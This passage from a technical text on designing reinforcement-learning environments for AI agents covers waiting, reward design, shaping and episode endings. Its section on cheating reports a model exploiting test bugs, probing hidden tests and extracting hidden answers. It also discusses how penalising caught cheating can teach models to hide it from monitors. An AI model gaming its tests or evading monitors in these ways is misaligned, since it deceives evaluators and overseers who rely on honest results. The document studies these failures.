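A no-op, which lets time pass, is useless in an environment that changes only when the agent acts. If the coupon agent does nothing for a turn, the files stay the same and it has one fewer turn left. But in other environments, an agent may need to wait for a web page to load, a test suite to run or a colleague to reply. Without a no-op, it has to do something at every timestep, even when any intervention would make things worse.

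Atari research used the no-op in two ways. It was one of up to 18 joystick and button actions, and a player of *Pong* needs it whenever the paddle is already in the right place. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih and colleagues (2015) also began each test episode with a random number of no-ops, up to 30. The Atari emulator was deterministic, so an agent that always started from the same frame could succeed by repeating a memorised sequence of moves. The random no-ops varied the starting position, but they gave at most a few dozen different starts, and the game remained deterministic after that. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado and colleagues, 2018) therefore recommended "sticky actions" instead, where the emulator repeats the agent's previous action with a probability of 0.25 at each step.

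Current agent environments often include a wait action whose duration the agent chooses. In *ARE* (2025), Meta's platform for simulated environments, an agent can wait for a fixed time or until the next notification. The simulation then jumps from one scheduled event to the next, so a scenario that spans hours can run in minutes. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) uses the platform to build tasks on a simulated smartphone. In one task, the agent has to message the colleagues the user will meet to ask who is ordering the cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. The correct policy is to send the messages, wait, check for replies and then act.

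Ending the episode is no substitute for waiting. An agent that waits gets a new observation and can still order the cab, but once the episode ends, it can't order the cab or earn any later reward. The smartphone environment also has a pause between these two. When the agent reports back to the user, the simulated clock stops until the user's next message. If an agent reports "I have asked them" and expects to continue three minutes later, those three minutes won't pass until the user writes again. The agents in Chen and colleagues' system likewise have separate actions for waiting, declaring success or failure, and submitting an answer.

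In an analysis of computer-use agents on *OSWorld 2.0*, 13.9% of actions were waits, even though the software already paused for three seconds after every action. Waiting could not solve every timing problem. In a hotel-booking task, an advertisement kept moving across the screen, and its close button had moved by the time the agent clicked. Waiting again would only have given the agent another screenshot that would soon be out of date.

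The designer can also build waiting into other actions, such as a command that returns only when its program has finished. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) deliberately omits this kind of command from its terminal environment, so the agent has to decide when to look at the output, interrupt the program or work on something else. *Learning to Wait* (2025) studies part of this decision on its own. A job finishes after an unknown time, and the agent can either sleep for a chosen period or check whether the job is done. Checking every minute wastes actions, but an agent that sleeps for an hour may keep waiting after the job has finished.

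Sometimes an agent does nothing without having chosen to. In *ROAR* (2026), a set of real-time shooting games, the game advances at fixed intervals and carries out a default action if the agent hasn't answered. Thinking also uses up time in *Gaia2*. On its time-sensitive tasks, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 0% when the clock ran during its reasoning and 34.4% when it didn't. Claude Sonnet 4, which responds faster, scored 8.1% and 26.7%. These are 2025 models, but the comparison shows that the same policy's score can depend heavily on whether the environment pauses while it reasons.

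### When doing nothing is the best policy

Suppose a designer charges the agent for acting, perhaps to save computation. Each action costs 0.05, a no-op is free, success earns 1, and γ is 1. If an attempt takes 15 turns and succeeds with probability $p$, its expected return is

$$p - 15 \times 0.05 = p - 0.75.$$

An agent that chooses only no-ops gets a reward of 0. Acting therefore has a higher expected reward only if the chance of success exceeds 75%. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time would average −0.35, so it would do better by doing nothing.

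This is a particular danger early in training, when the agent still fails often. For example, a GRPO group of ten attempts might include five that do nothing, two that act and succeed, and three that act and fail. The returns are 0 for each idle attempt, 0.25 for each success and −0.75 for each failure, which give scores of about +0.45, +1.10 and −1.48. Successes still score highest, but the five attempts that acted have a combined score of −2.25, so the update favours idleness overall. As the agent acts less, it also sees fewer successes to learn from. Cutting the action penalty to 0.01 lowers the threshold to 0.15. Penalising no-ops as well removes the advantage of idling, but can encourage the agent to quit early.

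The threshold of 0.75 applies to an agent that commits to all 15 turns. After 10 turns, only the 0.25 penalty for the remaining five matters, so the agent should continue if its chance of success is above 0.25. Being able to stop can also make a doubtful task worth starting. Suppose 60% of tasks are certain to succeed, the rest are impossible, and one turn of inspection shows which kind the agent has. An agent that commits to all 15 turns on every task would average −0.15. An agent that inspects first and then idles on the impossible tasks averages 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.13.

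Waiting has a different cost from giving up. If the agent takes $n$ no-ops and then completes a task in $m$ turns, with a reward of 1 at the end, its return is

$$\gamma^{\,n+m-1}.$$

With γ = 1, delay does not reduce the return as long as the reward stays available and the agent finishes within the limit, so training does not favor finishing sooner. With γ = 0.95, the return on the six-turn coupon repair falls from 0.77 to 0.46 if the agent first idles for ten turns. A 5% chance per turn that the opportunity disappears would have the same effect on the expected return even with γ = 1.

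Waiting can still be worthwhile with γ below 1. Suppose an agent can submit now with a 50% chance of success, or wait for a colleague's reply that would raise the chance to 90%. With γ = 0.95, waiting $n$ turns is better if $0.9 \times 0.95^n$ is greater than 0.5, which holds for up to 11 turns. The result depends on how the environment counts time. One action that waits for three minutes is one timestep and multiplies the later reward by 0.95. Waiting the same three minutes in 180 one-second no-ops multiplies it by about 0.0001. To make the two equivalent, a designer has to discount by elapsed time instead of by action.

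### The program that paused Tetris

Discounting gives the agent an incentive to collect rewards early and put off penalties. With γ = 0.95, a penalty of −1 counts as only −0.36 if the agent can delay it for 20 timesteps, and as nothing if the agent can delay it forever.

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings and Time Travel* (Tom Murphy, 2013) describes a game-playing program. The program searched a recording of Murphy playing for values in the console's memory that tended to rise, such as the score. It then tried out button presses in an emulator, where it could save and restore the game, and chose those that led to higher values. In Tetris it stacked the pieces badly, then paused the game just before the next piece would have ended it, and left it paused.

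The program found the pause by testing possible futures in the emulator, not by reinforcement learning. It had no reward from the game's designer and did not improve a policy over many episodes, so the case is evidence about objectives and action sets more than about what training produces. A trained agent has the same incentive to pause if losing gives −1 and a paused game gives 0. If the only rewards are for clearing lines, pausing and losing are both worth 0 from that point on, and an agent that paused too early would lose the chance to score more points. The agent would also have to try the pause button near a loss often enough during training to learn its effect. A designer can prevent the problem by leaving pause out of the action set or, with γ = 1, by treating a game still paused at the time limit as a loss.

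### Inaction as a baseline for side effects

The no-op also provides a baseline for measuring what the agent's other actions change. An agent rewarded only for crossing a room has no reason to avoid breaking a vase in its way. Nobody can list everything the agent should leave alone, so some researchers add a general penalty for making the world different from how it would have been if the agent had done nothing.

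Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure what the agent has made harder to reach. Let $R(x; y)$ be 1 if state $y$ is immediately available from state $x$, 0 if it is impossible to reach, and something in between if it takes time. If $s_t$ is the actual state and $s'_t$ the state after inaction, the penalty is

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\; 0\big),$$

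where $|S|$ is the number of states. In a world with ten states, five of them with the vase intact, breaking the vase gives a penalty of about 0.5 if travel time is negligible. Moving a chair costs little because the agent can move it back.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in *Conservative Agency* (2020), instead uses a set of auxiliary goals unrelated to the task. For each goal $i$, $Q_i(s, a)$ is the return the agent could obtain on that goal after taking action $a$. With ∅ for the no-op, the penalty before scaling is

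$$\sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing)\,\big|.$$

Suppose an action changes what the agent could achieve on three such goals from 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The penalty is 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.9. Relative reachability counts only losses, but this method counts the gain on the third goal too, because it is also meant to discourage the agent from acquiring power that its task doesn't require.

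Both methods depend on what "doing nothing" means. Comparing with the starting state penalises changes that the agent did not cause, so an agent might stop a person from eating a meal in order to keep the food as it was. Comparing with a world where the agent had been idle from the beginning avoids this but creates another problem. Suppose the agent is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would have carried it to destruction. After collecting the reward, the agent can reduce the difference from the idle world by putting the vase back on the belt. The stepwise version compares only with what would happen if the agent did nothing from its present state. The rescued vase is now part of that baseline, so the agent gains nothing by destroying it.

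A more basic objection is that inaction can be harmful. If a driver on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, and almost any careless manoeuvre looks acceptable by comparison. One reply is to replace the no-op with a safe default, such as staying in the lane and slowing down. This works where people know a safe default, but it requires some of the task-specific knowledge that the general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Another reply is that the penalty only has to discourage new damage, while the task reward can give the agent a reason to prevent harm already under way. But the penalty and the reward can conflict. If the agent has left a door open and the wind is about to knock over a vase, the stepwise baseline already includes the open door and the broken vase. Relative reachability then gives the agent no reason to close the door. Attainable utility preservation may even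 penalise closing it, since saving the vase changes what the agent could achieve.

The original experiments used small grid worlds, where a program can compute which states are reachable. A desktop has far too many states for that, so *OSWorld 2.0* instead uses specific checks for side effects. In one case, an agent uploaded a software project and exposed a secret access key stored in one of the project's files. In another, an agent downloaded 372 megabytes of audio onto a computer with about 398 megabytes free and filled the disk. An inaction baseline could in principle detect both side effects, but relative reachability would treat the full disk as a minor effect if the agent could delete the files. Relative reachability could also penalise uploading the project, which was the task. The designer would still have to choose a penalty large enough to protect the key but small enough that the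 agent would not prefer to do nothing.

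## Assigning reward

In the basic learning rule, reward only weights the updates, so the agent doesn't need to observe it. The coupon agent reads its instructions, the files and the test output, but the reward of 1 for a successful repair exists only in the training software, which computes it after the agent's last token. A designer can display the score, as many video games do, which makes it an observation like any other. Whether an agent comes to want reward is a separate question from how reward trains it.

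Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as taking larger steps, and GRPO cancels this effect when it divides by the standard deviation. With γ = 1, adding the same bonus to the final reward of every episode makes no difference on average, but adding a bonus to every turn favors longer episodes. Suppose the coupon agent gets an extra 0.1 per turn. A six-turn repair then returns 1.6, while running commands for 20 turns without submitting returns 2.0. The best policy is to submit a correct repair on turn 20, for a return of 3.0.

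### Where the reward comes from

Automatic checks are consistent and take few resources to run. Besides software tests, Yang and colleagues list rules that compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, rules that check a response's format, and measures of how closely a program's structure matches a reference solution. Each measures something narrower than what the designer wants. A test suite may pass a repair that works only for the tested inputs, and a structural comparison may penalise a correct program that takes an unusual approach.

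Suppose a check passes a fraction $f$ of wrong results and rejects a fraction $m$ of right ones, at random. An agent that succeeds with probability $p$ gets an average reward of

$$(1-m)\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (1-m-f)\,p.$$

As long as $m + f$ is below 1, the average reward still rises with $p$, so random errors slow learning without changing which policy is best. These errors do more damage on hard tasks. If a test passes 5% of faulty repairs, an agent that succeeds 40% of the time earns 7% of its rewards for faulty work, while one that succeeds 2% of the time earns 71% of its rewards that way. If the same kind of faulty repair passes every time, the error is no longer random, and training makes that kind of repair more common.

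People can judge qualities that no test measures, such as whether a report is clear, but they are slow and expensive, and they may not notice when a confident report describes work the agent never did. Their standards can also shift as the agent improves. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) cites research by MacGlashan and colleagues in which the rewards people gave tended to depend on the agent's whole policy, not just on its current state. For example, a trainer might praise a clumsy first attempt and later ignore the same behaviour from a more skilful agent.

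Since people can't rate millions of attempts, developers often train a reward model on a sample of human comparisons. A person sees two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and picks the better one. The model learns a score $r$ for each response so that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}.$$

If the reward model scores one response 1 point above another, the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scored response is 73%. With a gap of 3 points, it is 95%. The model is most reliable on responses similar to the ones people compared, but training moves the agent towards any response the model scores highly, including unfamiliar ones it overrates. One remedy in Yang and colleagues' survey is to combine the outputs of several reward models. This helps if the models make different mistakes, but not if they all learned the same bias from their data, such as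 a preference for long answers.

A language model can also judge the work directly from written instructions. It needs no training on comparisons and can assess work that has no single right answer. But it may miss the same subtle fault every time, and persuasive wording in the agent's output can raise the score. Training a reward model on a language model's preferences instead of human labels costs less but introduces the same kinds of error.

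*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* gives a mathematical reason to expect problems when a reward function measures the intended goal imperfectly. Two reward functions are "hackable" if some change of policy raises the expected return on one and lowers it on the other. Any two reward functions that rank policies differently are hackable over the set of all policies that can choose actions at random, unless one of the functions is constant. This is because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function defines an uphill direction in the space of these frequencies. If the two directions differ, some small step goes up on one function and down on the other. Useful pairs that are not hackable always exist for a finite set of policies. The result for the full set of policies proves that a harmful change exists, but not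 that training will find it, so the starting policy and the amount of training still matter.

### One outcome reward or a reward at each step

Drawing on earlier work by Sorg, Abel and colleagues describe two roles for reward. It defines the task, and it can provide "bread crumbs" that make the task easier to learn. An outcome reward mainly defines the task. It leaves the agent free to find its own route but gives little guidance when success is rare. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time, a GRPO group of ten attempts contains no success about 90% of the time, and the agent learns nothing from it.

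Step rewards supply more guidance. A process reward model, for example, scores each step of a solution. Yang and colleagues trace its large-scale use to Lightman and colleagues, who had people label each step of mathematical solutions. Later teams reduced the labeling cost by having the model continue from each step several times and counting how often it reached the right answer. With eight continuations and a true success rate of 50%, this estimate has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, far too large to detect the 5-point gain from running the test on turn 1 of the coupon repair. For that gain to equal two standard errors, the estimate would need about 800 continuations from before the step and 800 from after it.

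Continuations also measure whether this model can finish, not whether the step was correct. A faulty step scores well if the model usually corrects the fault later. Yang and colleagues cite a comparison in which labels from continuations were often worse than human labels.

When an agent uses tools, there may be no reliable way to check an intermediate step. Zhang examined 42 credit-assignment methods in full and found that 32 explicitly try to deal with this problem. Until it is tested, a high score from a judge or critic is only a prediction that the step helped. Zhang recommends testing these scores against real continuations, ideally from a restored copy of the environment.

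### A loop that pays more than finishing

An agent may also be able to collect step rewards without completing the task. Suppose a racing agent can finish in 10 steps for a reward of 10, which ends the episode. It can also circle past a target that pays 1 every 5 steps and brings it back to where it started. With γ = 0.99, finishing at once is worth

$$10 \times 0.99^{9} \approx 9.1.$$

Circling forever is worth

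$$0.99^4 + 0.99^9 + 0.99^{14} + \dots = \frac{0.99^4}{1 - 0.99^5} \approx 19.6,$$

more than twice as much. A limit of 40 steps allows only eight circuits, which are worth about 6.5. Finishing is then better than circling for the whole episode, and it remains so up to a limit of 60 steps. At 65 steps, circling comes out ahead again.

The time limit doesn't remove the incentive to circle, however, because the agent can make six circuits in the first 30 steps and then finish on step 40.

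| Policy | No time limit | 40-step limit |
|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Circle until the episode ends | 19.6 | 6.5 |
| Circle for 30 steps, then finish | 11.9 | 11.9 |

Circling once before finishing adds 0.96 to the agent's return but delays the final reward by five steps, which lowers its discounted value by about 0.45. The agent therefore gains by circling first whenever it has time. To make finishing at once the best policy, the designer would have to raise the final reward above about 21.5 or stop the target from giving reward more than once.

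In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent that learned to exploit a loop of this kind in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which hitting targets earns points (*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016). According to the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, the agent found a sheltered lagoon with three targets and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet scored more than it could have by completing the course normally. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward (an extra reward intended to guide learning) that changed the best policy. The agent was primitive by current standards, but the rewards from such a loop add up in the same way for a more capable agent.

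### Shaping rewards that preserve the best policy

A simulated bicycle showed the same problem in 1998. Its designers, Randløv and Alstrøm, rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides (2016) give a simplified version in which every step has a reward of −1 and a step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then give a total reward of 1, so the bicycle can collect reward forever without reaching the goal. If a step back also carries a penalty of 3, the bonus and penalty cancel, and the two steps give a total of −2, as they would without either.

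Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this correction. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, that is higher for more promising states. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the agent gets the ordinary reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Let $s_1$ be the state at the start of an episode and $s_{T+1}$ the state after the last of its $T$ actions. When the software adds up the discounted bonuses, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

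$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} \gamma^{k-1}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big] = \gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1).$$

The agent can't affect $\Phi(s_1)$ because it has not acted yet, but it can affect $\Phi(s_{T+1})$ because its actions influence where the episode ends. The best policy is therefore guaranteed to stay the same only if the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that an agent can come to prefer a worse outcome if final states have nonzero potential. Suppose an agent chooses between a final state with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.99, the agent gets 990 for the first and 109.9 for the second. Removing only the last shaping bonus does not solve the problem, because the same difference in potential can occur one step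 earlier. The potential has to be zero in whichever state an episode ends, including at a time limit, but that state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

In the coupon repair, the designer might set the potential to 0.5 while the code is correct and 0 while it is faulty, with γ = 1. The correct edit on turn 4 earns 0.5 immediately. Running the test again earns nothing, and breaking the code loses 0.5. Submitting the repair earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the total is still 1. If the agent never submits, the software deducts 0.5 at the turn limit and the total is 0. Without that deduction, the agent would keep 0.5 for a task it had failed.

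The shaped return from timestep $t$ is $G_t - \Phi(s_t)$, so in REINFORCE the potential has the same effect as a baseline. A potential close to the true value of the state reduces noise. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves a related result: in algorithms that store an estimated return for each action in each state, shaping leads to the same updates as starting those estimates from the potential. The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, but finding that function requires solving the task.

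Potential-based shaping has no effect on GRPO when GRPO uses only the undiscounted total reward of each attempt. All attempts at a task start from the same state, so shaping changes every total by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_1)$, and subtracting the group average removes this change. Shaping can help only algorithms that give different credit to different turns.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, apart from rescaling the reward, any change without the potential form can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Such a change may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to check.

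### Cheating by current agents

Training rewards any behaviour that passes the check, whether or not the designer intended it. Getting high reward in a way the designer would not have wanted is called reward hacking. Software agents have many opportunities for it because they can often read or change files connected with the tests.

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that cheating had made the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost impossible to measure. METR tested the model on over 100 coding tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used disallowed strategies. In some intermediate submissions, the model included code designed to reveal information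 about hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
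| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. METR considers none of them a robust measurement and cautions that the instructions and surrounding software can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

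These were evaluation runs, so they do not show which training rewards produced the behaviour. They do show how much a score can depend on detecting cheating, as can a training reward. Suppose an exploit passes the tests 90% of the time and earns 0 if a monitor catches it. For honest work to earn more reward on average, the monitor has to catch more than 56% of exploits if honest work succeeds 40% of the time, and more than 94% if it succeeds 5% of the time. Exploits that need many steps of preparation also depend on how far ahead training rewards the agent for planning.

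Penalising the cheating that the monitor catches can also teach an agent to hide it. METR therefore found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so visible, and praised OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, where signs of cheating may appear. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection.

### What a sum of rewards can express

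Even if a check had no loopholes, some goals might be impossible to express as a reward. The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004, holds that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Abel and colleagues tested this idea for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action.

One task that no Markov reward can express has two states and two actions, and the agent has to choose a different action in each state. For example, a robot visits two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and has to press a different colour in each. With a Markov reward, the return is one amount for the button pressed in the first room plus another for the button pressed in the second. The returns for red–blue and blue–red therefore add up to the same total as those for red–red and blue–blue, so the two acceptable policies can't both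 have higher returns than the two unacceptable ones. Another task that no Markov reward can express is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction the agent chooses.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. Whether a Markov reward can express a task depends on what the state includes. If it includes the colour of the first button, a Markov reward can favour a different colour in the second room.

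*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly when a Markov reward can express a goal. The paper defines a goal as preferences between histories, including gambles over histories, and compares policies by the histories they produce. This excludes another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, a task that specifies what the agent should do in a state it never reaches. A Markov reward can then express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of expected utility theory.

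| Condition | What it requires | A goal that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Treating justice and mercy as impossible to compare |
| Transitivity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order | Keeping the average rate of harm below a limit |
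| Continuity | If A is better than B and B than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Giving safety absolute priority over speed |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step | Pressing different colours in the two rooms |

The robot violates the last condition because pressing red first makes blue the better second choice, while pressing blue first makes red better. No factor of zero or more can reverse a preference in this way. When all five conditions hold, the utility $u$ of a history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$ is

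$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

This has the same form as the return, except that the discount factor can vary from step to step. If the reward can depend on the whole history, the four standard axioms are enough. The reward for each step is then the change in utility that step brings.

Many language-model agents already receive rewards that depend on the history, since the training software can inspect a complete episode before it assigns the outcome reward. The software could easily check that the robot pressed two different colours. Limits on averages are harder to express as rewards. Suppose a company wants an agent to solve as many tasks as possible while deleting important data in at most 1% of them. Agent A solves 80% and deletes data in 1%, while agent B solves 90% and deletes data in 2%, so the company has to choose A. Now suppose the company gives half the tasks to a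 read-only agent that solves nothing and deletes nothing, and the other half to A or B. The combination with A solves 40% of all tasks and deletes data in 0.5%, while the combination with B solves 45% and deletes data in 1%. Both are within the limit, so the company now prefers B.

No fixed penalty for deletion matches both choices. If a solved task earns 1, the penalty would have to be above 10 to favour A in the first case and below 10 to favour B in the second. Bowling and colleagues exclude limits of this kind from their definition of a goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead stresses what the hypothesis leaves out, including goals whose values can't be compared or measured on a common scale. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines further cases, such as goals with several objectives or an aversion to risk.

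Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it represents. They point out that Bowling and colleagues' result depends on one way of comparing policies, and they expect other ways to be worth studying. Meanwhile, a developer who needs to limit average harm can raise the penalty during training whenever the agent exceeds the limit and lower it when the agent is safely below. The reward function then changes with the agent's behaviour.

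## Ending the episode

A return counts rewards only up to the end of the episode, so the rule for ending an episode affects what the agent learns. An ending is a termination if it is part of the task, such as checkmate, a fall or the submission of a repair, and no further reward is possible after it. It is a truncation if the training software stops the agent, usually at a limit on time, turns or tokens, when the agent might have received more reward by continuing.

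GEM, the framework of Liu and colleagues, reports the two separately. It follows the interface of Gym, OpenAI's toolkit for reinforcement learning environments, in which each action returns five items:

```
next_obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
```

When the coupon agent submits a correct repair on turn 6, the reward is 1, `terminated` is true and `truncated` is false. If the software stops the agent after turn 20, the reward is 0, and normally `terminated` is false and `truncated` is true. The loop that runs the agent stops when either flag is true, but an algorithm with a critic has to treat the two endings differently.

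### Time limits and the critic

A critic usually learns by bootstrapping, which means using its own estimate of the next state's value in place of rewards the agent has not yet collected. After a reward $r$ and a move to state $s'$, the critic adjusts its estimate for the previous state towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma V(s').$$

At a termination the target is just $r$, since no reward can follow.

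Suppose a simulated robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright, with γ = 0.99. If it can balance forever, every state is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100. Now suppose the software stops each episode after 200 steps and treats the stop as a termination. The target for the last state is then 1, when it should be 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the robot looks the same on every step, the critic can't tell the last step from the others and settles on a compromise. One update in 200 leaves out the future, which brings the estimate down to

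$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.99 \times \frac{199}{200}} \approx 67.$$

This error grows as the agent improves, because a robot that falls early seldom reaches the time limit. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) reports this pattern in simulated walking tasks. Standard PPO often did as well at first as a version that received the remaining time as an input, then levelled off as more episodes ran to the limit.

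Pardo and colleagues propose two remedies. If the limit is part of the task, the designer should show the agent how much time remains and treat the limit as a true end. Otherwise, states that differ only in the time left look the same to the agent, as in the earlier example of the missing turn count. If the limit exists only for training, perhaps to give the agent many different starting situations, the critic should bootstrap at the limit as it would on any other step. They call this partial-episode bootstrapping.

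The two remedies can lead to opposite behaviour. In one small grid, the reward was 50 for reaching one corner, 20 for reaching the opposite corner and -1 for each move, and episodes lasted at most three steps. An agent with neither remedy always headed for the nearest goal, even when it was too far away to reach in time. The agent whose input included the time left stayed put in those cases, and the agent that bootstrapped at the limit headed for the more rewarding goal.

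An agent controlling Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, received the time left in each 300-step episode as input and learned to dive forward just before the end. This is the right policy if only the distance covered in 300 steps matters, but the robot falls if it has to keep going. Another agent, which bootstrapped at the time limit, trained only on 200-step episodes but learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

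The same choice applies to a coding agent with a critic. Suppose that after turn 20 the coupon agent has repaired the code but not submitted it, and the critic estimates a 90% chance of success. If users will run the agent with the same 20-turn limit, the target should be 0. If the limit only saves computation during training, the target should be 0.9.

Pardo and colleagues caution that bootstrapping requires reliable value estimates. With γ = 1 and no reward until submission, the critic's target at each step before submission is $0 + V(s')$. If an agent runs pointless commands until the limit and the critic values every state in that loop at 0.9, each target is also 0.9, and nothing in the episode corrects the estimate.

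The software also has to bootstrap from the right observation. GEM can restart an environment automatically, and the next observation may then belong to a new task. An algorithm that ignored the flags would count the new task's value toward the old task.

### Agents that choose when to stop

A language-model agent partly controls how long its episodes last. Yang and colleagues describe a response as ending when the model produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches a maximum length. An agent that uses tools can also decide when to submit. GRPO has no critic to estimate the reward a truncated attempt would have received, so the designer has to assign the attempt a reward or leave it out.

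*DAPO* (2025), a method for training models to reason at length, began with the usual approach of penalising attempts cut off at the length limit. A correct answer earned 1 and anything else earned −1, so sound reasoning that ran out of space scored the same as a wrong answer. Excluding truncated attempts from the update raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%. But a model with no good answer can then avoid the penalty by writing until it reaches the limit, because a wrong answer lowers the probability of what the model wrote and a truncated attempt does not.

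*DAPO* later added a graduated penalty. For a response of $n$ tokens, the addition to the reward is

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & n \le 16{,}384 \\ \dfrac{16{,}384 - n}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < n \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & n > 20{,}480. \end{cases}$$

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore gets a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, still well above the reward for a short wrong answer. Accuracy rose from 38% to 41% with this addition, equivalent to about one problem on a 30-problem exam. The team added its techniques one after another, so the size of each gain may depend on the order.

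In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a sharper rule to shorten the reasoning of models that already reason well. The software discards everything past a cutoff before it checks the answer. With a cutoff of 4,000 tokens, a correct answer earns 1 if it finishes at token 3,999 and 0 if it finishes at token 4,001. The team lowered the cutoff from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000 tokens, then tested the models on four mathematics benchmarks with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

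| Model | Average tokens, before and after | Average accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 → 3,574 | 56.8% → 57.4% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 5,914 → 3,370 | 65.7% → 63.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 8,763 → 4,494 | 85.6% → 82.4% |

The first model had learned by imitating a stronger one and had not yet had reinforcement learning, so gains from its first round may have offset any harm from the shorter reasoning. The other two had already had reinforcement learning, and both lost some accuracy. Part of the loss reflects the team's decision to keep the version of each model that wrote the least, as long as its accuracy on a validation set had fallen by no more than a tenth. Lowering the cutoff in stages helped the second model, which scored only 61.7% when the team trained it with a 2,000-token cutoff from the start.

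All three models still wrote far more than 2,000 tokens on hard problems, with QwQ-32B averaging 7,631 tokens on AIME. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that the models kept their ability to reason at length. The long outputs may also have a simpler cause. If every attempt at a hard problem runs past the cutoff, they all score 0, and GRPO gets no training signal from that problem.

The ThinkPrune prompts also stated the model's limit during training. Length controlled policy optimisation (LCPO) puts a different token budget in each prompt and reduces the reward in proportion to how far the response's length is from that budget. The agent learns to follow the stated length, so the user can choose how much computation to use on each question, which isn't possible with an agent trained with a single cutoff.

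*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) gives a bonus for brevity only to correct answers, so a wrong answer gains nothing from being short. The bonus shrinks as the answer gets longer but never falls below a set minimum. According to Liu and colleagues, developers who train many-turn agents with GRPO, which normally ignores the discount factor, have often adjusted the maximum number of turns until the agent works efficiently.

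### When quitting pays

A penalty on every timestep, meant to discourage wasted effort, can teach the agent to give up. Suppose each turn subtracts 0.05 from the reward, success adds 1, γ is 1, and the agent can end the episode at any time. If a serious attempt takes 15 turns and succeeds 60% of the time, its expected return is 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15, so the agent does better by quitting immediately.

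| Policy | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Idle for 20 turns | 20 × (−0.05) = −1.00 |
| Make the 15-turn attempt | 0.6 − 15 × 0.05 = −0.15 |
| Quit after one turn | −0.05 |

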